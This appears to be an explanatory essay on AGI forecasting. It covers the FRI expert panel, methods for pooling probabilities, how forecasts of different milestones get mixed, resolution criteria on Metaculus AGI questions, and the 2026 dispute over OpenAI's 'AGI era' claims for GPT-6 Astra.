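The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel addresses some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. The institute plans monthly surveys for three years. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and a sample of the public. Members also explain their forecasts in writing, so readers can sometimes see what a person meant.

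In the survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

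This wording covers both occupations and tasks and sets a threshold for each, so respondents have to assume less. The superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, both on the same condition. But a footnote in the institute's summary departs from this wording by describing the AGI as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

The same survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Changes in wording or sample can't explain the rise.

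About a quarter of the participants moved by more than one level, though, with 15 per cent going up and 11 per cent going down. Some will have learned something in the intervening nine months. But since so many moved in opposite directions, part of the movement may just reflect unsteady opinions, which the format effect also suggests.

Questions about concrete measurements are easier to check. The panel also forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80 per cent success rate, that METR would measure for any AI system by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

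The organisers of a carefully run panel can still misreport what they asked its members. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had been "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, so the experts were forecasting a share of votes rather than the chance of rapid progress.

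Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance, and expects 80 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17 per cent if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.233, or about 23 per cent, which is more than twice the forecaster's probability of rapid progress. After the criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

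### Averaging over wordings

Adamczewski recommends combining the answers about tasks with those about occupations into one forecast. The combined forecast weights the two sets equally and uses a different averaging method from that of Grace and colleagues. It gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103.

The main argument for pooling is that readers otherwise choose which date to use. Among the first twenty articles that Adamczewski found citing the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both dates. A reader of this literature would rarely learn that a similar question had produced a date 69 years later. Adamczewski also points out that Grace and colleagues already average over the two answer formats, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle should also reject the 2047 HLMI date.

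Averaging answers across different wordings makes the result depend less on any one of them. If one version pushes people towards early dates and another towards late ones, some of the error cancels. If the organisers keep the same mix of versions from round to round, they can still track changes in opinion.

But errors cancel only if the versions are about the same event and the underlying belief lies between the answers. If the respondents were picturing two different events, 2073 doesn't forecast either one. If they had no settled belief, the date partly reflects the mix of questions. The date also depends on the choice to weight the versions equally. Counting every usable answer once would put 69 per cent of the weight on the tasks version and make the date earlier, and adding a third version of the question could change it again.

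## Combining forecasts of different events

Adamczewski averaged survey answers about tasks with answers about occupations without knowing whether the respondents had pictured the same event in both cases. Anyone who merges forecasts from several sources into a single AGI date also risks combining forecasts of different events, and those events often differ more obviously. Analysts can sometimes convert a forecast of one event into a forecast of another before averaging, but they need information that forecasters rarely publish.

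### Two ways to pool probabilities

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities for the same event into one. The simplest way is to take the arithmetic mean. With n forecasters,

pooled p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The other common method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

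pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

pooled p = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds).

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts, one of whom gives an event a 10 per cent chance and the other 1 per cent. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 5.5 per cent. The geometric mean of their odds, 1/9 and 1/99, is about 1/30, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2 per cent.

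The arithmetic mean makes sense if you think one of the experts is right but have no idea which. Your own probability is then half of 10 per cent plus half of 1 per cent, or 5.5 per cent. But the mean barely changes if the second expert becomes much more confident. If that expert's forecast fell from 1 to 0.01 per cent, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 5.5 to 5.0 per cent, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 3.2 to 0.3 per cent. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity is useful if the expert knows something, but a drawback if the expert is just overconfident. With the geometric mean, a single forecast of zero also makes the pooled odds zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

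The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasters pool before or after updating on new evidence, provided they all learn the same fact and agree on how strongly it counts. Across about 850 settled Metaculus questions, the geometric mean was slightly more accurate than the arithmetic mean, though giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than the choice between the two. Nobody can run the same comparison on AGI forecasts yet.

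Both methods assume that everyone is forecasting the same event. Averaging 10 per cent and 1 per cent gives a probability of rain only if both experts were forecasting rain. The argument about new evidence also fails when the events differ, because a fact that doubles the odds of one event may barely change the odds of another.

### Converting one event into another

Suppose forecaster A gives a 50 per cent chance that some AI capability will exist by 2035, and forecaster B gives a 10 per cent chance that AI with this capability will be doing most paid work by then. The arithmetic mean of their answers is 30 per cent, but that isn't an estimate of either event's probability.

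To compare the two, we need to know how likely B thinks deployment is if the capability does arrive. Write C for the capability existing by 2035 and D for its deployment by 2035. Since D requires C,

P(D) = P(C) × P(D given C), so P(C) = P(D) / P(D given C).

| B's chance of deployment, given the capability | B's implied chance of the capability | Arithmetic mean with A's 50 per cent | Geometric mean of odds with A's 50 per cent |
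|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.10 / 0.20 = 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5 per cent | 31 per cent | 27 per cent |

If B expects slow adoption and puts the conditional chance at 20 per cent, A and B agree about the capability. If B puts it at 80 per cent, they disagree about the capability, and pooling gives 31 or 27 per cent, depending on the method. The original average of 30 per cent is close to these figures only by coincidence. If B had expected slow adoption, that average would have been 20 points too low.

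Agreement about one event can also hide disagreement about another. Suppose that A, like the cautious version of B, thinks deployment has only a 20 per cent chance given the capability. A's probability of deployment is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent. The version of B who expects fast adoption also gives deployment 10 per cent, although the two give the capability very different chances. Someone planning for unemployment could use that 10 per cent. But averaging the parts separately would give 31 per cent for the capability and 50 per cent for deployment given the capability, which multiply to about 16 per cent, higher than either forecaster believes. It is therefore safer to convert each person's forecast to the event of interest before pooling.

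For any two events X and Y, whether or not one requires the other, the conversion is

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) + P(not X) × P(Y given not X).

Both conditional probabilities have to come from the person whose forecast is being converted, because using somebody else's would assume away part of the disagreement. Without these probabilities, B's 10 per cent for deployment shows only that B gives the capability at least a 10 per cent chance.

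Converting a whole curve also requires a view on the delay between the events. If deployment always came exactly L years after the capability, the deployment curve would be the capability curve moved L years later:

F_D(t) = F_C(t − L).

In April 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project based his forecast for AGI on his forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. His median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and he added a year to get a median of 2031 for AGI. Adding a typical delay to the median is only an approximation if the delay is uncertain.

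Forecasters seldom publish the conditional probabilities that these conversions require. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, but the conditions they suggest are investment, strategic and diplomatic choices. Those would help a government choose a policy, whereas comparing forecasts of different events requires conditions that link one milestone to the next.

A similar gap affects forecasts based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for AI. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still give different dates for HLMI if one of them thinks the scores reveal less about progress towards it. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines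 of several decades. The two kinds of forecast are still related, since forecasters who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark gains. But to turn someone's forecast of scores into a forecast of HLMI, we need to know what that person thinks the scores imply.

### One forecaster, several dates

Even when the event is fixed, a single set of beliefs can produce several honest headline dates. Take a forecaster who thinks AGI can only arrive in one of five years, or never:

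| Arrival | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 | 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (per cent) | 30 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Total so far (per cent) | 30 | 45 | 55 | 70 | 80 | |

This forecaster could report any of these:

- 2028, the mode, which is the single most likely year
- 2030, the median if AGI happens at all
- 2035, the plain median, counting "never" as later than every date
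- 2042, the mean if AGI happens at all

The mean over all outcomes is undefined because "never" has no year to average. A mean that leaves out "never" is very sensitive to the far future. Moving the last 10 per cent from 2100 to 2200 would change this mean from 2042 to 2055 but would not change the other three dates.

Real forecasts can be just as lopsided. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published separate forecasts of when an automated coder would arrive. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance by June 2027, 50 per cent by January 2030 and 90 per cent by October 2070. Daniel Kokotajlo's 10 per cent date was only five months earlier than Lifland's, but his 90 per cent date, April 2030, was forty years earlier.

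Mixing up these quantities has already led to misleading news reports. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year (the mode), but Kokotajlo's median was 2028. When the group released a new model, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a delay. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects these reports. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 to December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years, but measuring from 2027 adds another year. The articles also presented the website's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings.

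That output was the date the model produces when every input is set to its own median, not the median of the model's results, and the two can be quite different. For example, suppose a technology needs three independent ingredients and each has an even chance of being ready by 2035. Setting each one to its median gives 2035, but the chance that all three are ready by then is only one in eight.

"Never" causes trouble in pooling as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked about AGI before 2100, so the 20 per cent left over covers both "after 2100" and "never". Separating the two can change the pooled forecast even for a much earlier date. Suppose two forecasters believe the following:

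| | By 2035 | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 10 per cent |
| The other | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 80 per cent |

The arithmetic mean for "by 2035" is 30 per cent however the alternatives are divided. The geometric mean of odds gives 25 per cent if the question is simply whether AGI arrives by 2035. But if the organiser takes geometric means of all three columns and rescales them to add up to 100, "by 2035" gets 32 per cent from the same forecasts. The disagreement over "later" and "never" lowers the geometric means of those two columns, and the rescaling adds some of the difference to "by 2035".

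Averaging dates can give a different result from averaging probabilities. If one person is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain of 2070, the average date is 2050, a year both of them rule out. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50 per cent chance by 2030 and no further increase until 2070, which at least preserves the disagreement.

### Making old forecasts comparable

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to put predictions going back to the 1950s on a common footing. They had a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some kind of date. Armstrong went through these and reduced each one to a single "median human-level AI estimate", using a few rules:

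- For a range of years, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year.
- For a group of experts, he used the median expert's prediction.
- If someone only gave a date for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used it without any correction.

The last rule deliberately mixes events. Armstrong and Sotala defended it by saying that the list had about as many predictions of weaker systems as of stronger ones, and few of either. That balance might keep the average about right, but mixing early and late milestones would still spread the dates out. One of the paper's main findings was that predictions varied widely, with gaps of fifty years common, and the rule may have somewhat exaggerated that spread.

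Armstrong also had to guess what some old predictions meant. For example, "within thirty years", written in 1970, could mean a range with a midpoint of 1985 or a deadline of 2000. Armstrong read extracts from the papers to decide, and the data were public so that others could make their own estimates.

Publishing the data made it possible to find an error in the paper. The paper had reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', with 34 per cent of the expert predictions and 39 per cent of the non-expert ones putting AI 16 to 25 years away. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* found that this comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", rather than whether the predictor was an expert. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had predictions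 in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. Among AGI researchers, 54 per cent of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 47 per cent among futurists. The data were very sparse, but they suggest that the groups did differ. The correction didn't change how the dates were coded, so the data still mix predictions of different events.

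A decade later, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla of Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of AGI or transformative AI. They kept whole probability curves instead of reducing each forecast to one date. Five of the forecasts came from explicit models:

- Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" estimates how much computing power a transformative system would need, by comparison with brains and evolution, and when that much would be affordable.
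- Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts and asks how likely the next ones are to succeed.
- An insights model extrapolates the rate of important discoveries.
- A model of whole brain emulation estimates when people could simulate a human brain in detail.
- A "phase transitions" model looks at how often the economy has moved to a much more productive way of working.

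The other five were judgements, from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, Metaculus, Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety.

Few of these sources had published a full curve, so the reviewers fitted one to whatever points they had, using a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100 per cent, so the method cannot allow for the possibility that the event never happens. It can also produce strange results near the present. Karnofsky had given transformative AI more than a 10 per cent chance by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The reviewers fitted only the last two figures, and their curve gave 10 per cent by 2024 and 24 per cent by 2030. They warned that it would probably miss important parts of his view.

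Eight staff members then weighted the forecasts by how much they trusted them, and the reviewers pooled each group separately:

| | Models | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling rule | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean of odds |
| Largest weight | Biological anchors, 0.50 | Samotsvety, 0.40 |
| Chance by 2030 | 8 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Chance by 2050 | 27 per cent | 57 per cent |
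| Median | 2089 | 2045 |

The reviewers used the arithmetic mean for the models because each model starts from different assumptions. A model's weight is the chance that its assumptions are right, and its output is the probability of transformative AI if they are. The judgements already take many considerations into account, so the reviewers pooled them as they would those of any group of experts.

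The choice of rule explains little of the gap between the two columns. For the ten published figures for 2050, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds both give 57 per cent for the judgements. For the models, they give 29 and 24 per cent respectively. The weights matter more than the rule for 2050. The reviewers warned that the combined model forecast was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the rule, which may be true further into the future. Staff members gave biological anchors weights ranging from 0.14 to 0.83, which imply probabilities of about 16 to 41 per cent by 2050.

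The models don't all forecast the same thing, which is a harder problem. The argument for the arithmetic mean works only if every model gives a probability of transformative AI. The brain emulation model gives a date for simulating a brain, which the reviewers suggested might be better read as a latest date for transformative AI if other approaches failed. The phase transitions model needs a further estimate of whether AI will cause the next transition. The brain emulation model had a weight of only 0.03, so including it distorted the combined forecast little, but the phase transitions model had a weight of 0.16.

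The judgement-based forecasts also mix different events. Samotsvety (2023) forecast when someone would develop a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the AI from a person. The AI had to match a human in the top 5 per cent who could consult experts. An AI could transform the economy but fail the test because of some harmless quirk, or pass the test but be too expensive to use widely. So neither passing the test nor transformative AI implies the other, and there is no simple way to convert a forecast of one into a forecast of the other. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla acknowledged that their sources forecast "slightly different things", which understates the difference. Their date of 2045 is better read as a summary of what trusted forecasters were saying about advanced AI in general than as a median date for any particular event.

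### Joining different events into a trend

The AI Futures Project's correction of the newspapers includes a chart of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI since 2018. It is useful because forecasters rarely document how their views have changed, and the group lists the statement behind almost every point. But the list also shows that the line joins forecasts of several events:

| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | What it was about | Median on the chart |
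|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Machines matching human intelligence: 30 per cent by 2040 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | HLMI: 40 per cent by 2040 | 2050 |
| November 2020 | The "point of no return": 50 per cent by 2030 | 2030 |
| November 2023 | AI able to automate 99 per cent of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| January 2026 | AGI in the sense of TED-AI | December 2030 |

The group says that the first two medians are its guesses from a single probability. The twenty-year drop during 2020 is more of a problem. Kokotajlo may well have become much more worried that year, but the event being forecast also changed, from HLMI to a point of no return that might come before it. Readers can't tell from the chart how much each change contributed to the drop. Lifland's line also combines forecasts of different events, because its 2021 value of 2060 was for transformative AI and used Karnofsky's numbers.

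The more recent part of Kokotajlo's line is easier to trust because nearly all his statements between January 2024 and January 2026 were about AGI. Over that period, the median moved from 2027 to the end of 2030. He may have meant slightly different things by the term at different times, but he made no obvious switch to another milestone.

The group's August 2026 forecast for an automated coder avoids the problem. Each author took a weighted average of the estimates from time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue. All three estimates are for the same event, so their average is a forecast of that event.

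## Writing a question that can be settled

An average of several forecasts means little unless the forecasters agree on what would count as the event happening. Forecasting platforms define this in resolution criteria, the conditions someone will later use to judge whether the event happened.

Decision analysts check such criteria with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future, but couldn't read your mind, could answer it without asking what you meant. "Will it rain tomorrow?" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know where and how much. "Will the gauge on the cricket ground hold more than a millimetre of water at six tomorrow evening?" passes. "Will there be AGI by 2030?" fails badly because the clairvoyant could watch every AI system at work in 2030 and still not know whether any of them counted as AGI.

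The clairvoyant test only checks whether a question's meaning is clear. The person who has to settle the question can't look inside a company's servers as a clairvoyant could, so the criteria also need to rest on evidence that will be public.

Another way to deal with a vague term is to name a judge. "Will most members of this panel agree in 2030 that AGI exists?" passes the test, because the clairvoyant can look up the vote. But forecasters must then predict the panel's opinions as well as AI progress.

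### Scoring

Once a yes-or-no question has an answer, anyone can score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

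Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence can expect a worse score, which here means a higher one. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 90 per cent instead raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Forecasts of dates can be scored the same way by checking the curve at chosen points, such as the probability of arrival by the end of 2027. But if two reasonable judges could read the criteria differently, the forecaster who said 70 per cent might get a score of 0.09 from one and 0.49 from the other.

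Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital is one of the few people who regularly grade their own AI predictions. In his yearly *State of AI Report*, he makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), reports that in the latest grading, two of the previous year's ten predictions were right, five partly right and three wrong. Benaich also has a sensible rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, not just the easiest.

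The last of the nine new predictions is "AGI 2027". As Lee points out, it comes with no definition, so there are no conditions to apply the rule to. Whoever grades it will have to choose a definition after seeing what AI can do, and that choice could decide the grade.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus has run two questions about the arrival of AGI since 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets the lower bar, with tasks meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. A system has to:

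- Do well, consistently, in a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. The prize was a yearly contest, and the silver medal was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in typed conversation.
- Score at least 90 per cent on a set of Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that readers can only interpret using everyday knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. Change "big" to "small" and "it" becomes the suitcase.
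- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The game is hard for AI because a player has to get a long series of moves right before scoring any points.
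- Do all of this as one unified system, which could, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game.

Barnett wrote the stronger question, with tasks that at least some people can do:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. The participants can send each other images and audio files as well as text.
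- Assemble a detailed model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The system can use any suitable robot hardware.
- Average 90 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with at least 75 per cent in every subject.
- Solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.
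- Again, do all of this as one unified system.

Most of these criteria are far more precise than "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", but some specify the wrong things. The limit on SAT exams in the training data passes the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant could count them, but outsiders usually can't check it because AI companies rarely disclose what their models were trained on. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than nine exams, so Metaculus's administrators may have to either overlook the condition or rule out most leading models for a reason unrelated to their mathematical ability.

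The minimum score for each MMLU subject has a different flaw. In 2024, Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked. A system that could answer virology questions correctly could still score below 75 per cent because the answer key is faulty.

### Where the two questions stand

Metaculus still listed both questions as open in the second half of 2026. The median for the weaker question was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The median for the stronger question was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,800 people had made forecasts on the weaker question and about 1,900 on the stronger.

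The medians have moved a good deal:

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median date for Barnett's question moved later by three and a half years during 2025, then earlier by nearly three years. The criteria stayed the same, so these dates all refer to the same event, unlike those in Kokotajlo's chart, which switches between events. But the median still reflects more than beliefs about AI. A forecaster might choose an earlier date because models improved, or a later one because nobody seems likely to organise a two-hour Turing test soon.

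The median forecast for the weaker question is more than a year later than it was in February 2025, even though AI improved rapidly in between. Forecasters may have been too optimistic about how soon AI would gain the remaining abilities. They may also have realised that the criteria depend on someone running an old-fashioned set of tests on a single system and publishing the results, which no AI company has much reason to do.

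### When the criteria stop working

The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019, so nobody can now win the medal that the weaker question mentions. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on the contest even more directly. Its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031. The question closed in March 2025 and resolved "Ambiguous", so we can't tell from it whether any of them forecast well.

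The weaker AGI question should be easier to settle because it only requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal. Somebody will still have to decide what type that was, because contest organisers changed the rules over the years and a five-minute chat is much easier to pass than a long interrogation. Settlement may also be delayed. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters and stood at 60 per cent when it closed, and in December 2024 it was still unsettled.

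Another difficulty is that different systems can meet different criteria years before any one system meets them all. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 or so that the weaker question requires, but it was not an expert at Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore, a program from Uber's AI laboratory, had completed the first level of that game in 2018, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and couldn't hold a conversation.

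The requirement for a unified system stops anyone from adding these achievements together, but it is harder to apply now that language models can write and run other programs. Suppose a model writes a small game-playing program, lets it practise for 90 hours, and then describes the program's progress in fluent English. The model itself might be unable to play a single room of the game. The criteria were meant to exclude a collection of specialist parts, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether this system is one.

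Readers also mistake the title of a question for its criteria. "The first general AI system" suggests something that could do anyone's job, but a system could meet all of Barnett's criteria without being able to run a shop. People have treated the Metaculus date as a forecast of transformative AI, for example, which is a much higher bar. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on Manifold, where people mostly bet play money on future events, gave a 76 per cent chance that the stronger criteria would turn out to be too weak. Only a few people had traded in it, and its author will settle it by deciding whether the system that meets the criteria feels like AGI.

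Titles can mislead further when one question builds on another. Metaculus also lists "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?", at 1 per cent, and a forecast that real growth in the world economy five years after AGI will be 7.4 per cent a year. Readers can't interpret either number without knowing what event starts the five years. A forecaster who expects AGI to be declared when a robot finishes a model car may forecast much lower growth than one who pictures machines that do all human work.

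### Barnett's second attempt

Barnett later wrote another question, which he considered more thorough and clearer. It drops the exam questions, the programming and the model car, and keeps only a stricter Turing test. The test has to be:

- long, with at least two consecutive hours of communication between the AI and the judges
- informed, meaning that all the judges and all the human participants have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails
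- adversarial, meaning that the judges try their best to expose the AI and the human participants try their best to show that they are human

The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human participants. With five human participants, this would happen if half the judges picked one of the people as most likely to be the machine. The question resolves on the date someone publishes a credible account of such a test, provided Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed and free of cheating.

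This fixes several of the earlier problems. It doesn't depend on a particular contest, and a single test can't be split between systems. Barnett also defined "pass" numerically, which the Loebner criterion doesn't do.

The pass mark of 50 per cent is quite generous. If the AI were indistinguishable from the five people, a judge guessing at random among the six would pick a person five times out of six, or 83 per cent of the time. An AI can therefore pass even if judges spot it much more often than they would by chance.

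Repeated attempts make passing easier still. Suppose a test has ten judges, each with a 70 per cent chance of spotting the AI. If they judge independently, the chance that at least five get it wrong is about 15 per cent. The question settles at the first successful test, though, so if ten groups each ran one, the chance of at least one pass would be

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80 per cent.

Administrators could rule that a test the AI passed by luck was not well designed, but then the forecast would depend partly on how strict they are. Requiring a minimum number of judges, or two passes in a row, would remove most of the problem.

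The narrower question is also further from some of the definitions people care about. An AI might imitate a person for two hours without being able to work for a week, and the question wouldn't require it to assemble anything.

### "The AGI era"

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to a report of the press briefing quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that he also expected people to look back in a couple of years and date AGI's creation to "about this time", possibly to Astra itself. A few days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

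Neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so the clairvoyant would have nothing to check.

Even a question about whether a company has claimed AGI, which leaves aside what AGI is, can be hard to settle. Metaculus once ran the question "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?", which resolved "No". The same question about Astra would have been hard to resolve. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Asked at the briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era." One administrator could count that as a claim by OpenAI because Brockman is its president, and another could count it as his personal opinion. The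 question would need to specify who speaks for OpenAI and whether the claim has to be formal.

Brockman's remark about looking back is easier to turn into a forecast. For example, a platform could ask whether most members of a named panel will agree in September 2028 that an AI system released by the end of 2026 was AGI. Brockman and his critics could give probabilities, and the panel's vote would settle the question, at least as a matter of opinion.

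The critics weren't all applying the same standard either. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and promised to eat his hat if nobody found something trivial that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. His prediction would be testable if it had a deadline and a way of deciding what is trivial. But OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work, so Walsh could be right and Astra could still be AGI by the charter's definition.

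Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions themselves. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. A clairvoyant would need to ask the same things before settling the question. Because there was no stable definition to judge Astra by, Johnson didn't believe it was AGI, but that is a better reason to withhold judgement than to answer "no".

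### Astra and the older tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared what was known about Astra with the tests for AGI that researchers have proposed over the decades. The society conceded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

Several of the proposals are practical. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The Robot Student Test requires a robot to take university classes and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires a machine to do the jobs people are paid to do. The Lovelace Test is more philosophical, since the machine must create something its designers can't explain from how they built it.

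Astra's scores on modern benchmarks were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, although its score varied with the test software. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said it was "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI".

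Many of the older tests had no results for Astra. The AGI Society's entries for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test cite evidence from earlier GPT models. Applying that evidence to a newer and stronger model may be reasonable, but it is an inference that strict criteria wouldn't allow.

At about the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the society was more careful about this result. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote. Abilities shown by several AI systems aren't necessarily abilities of Astra, but someone who read only that "OpenAI's AI" had solved the problem could easily credit Astra with all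 of it.

Huang's statement also drew a reply from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, who pointed to a list of tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The two had made the list for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. The ten tasks are roughly these:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and characters, and summarise it accurately.
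2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
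8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage treat success on at least eight tasks on the list as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Neither Brockman nor Huang offered such a threshold. The list also covers a much wider range of work than Metaculus's criteria.

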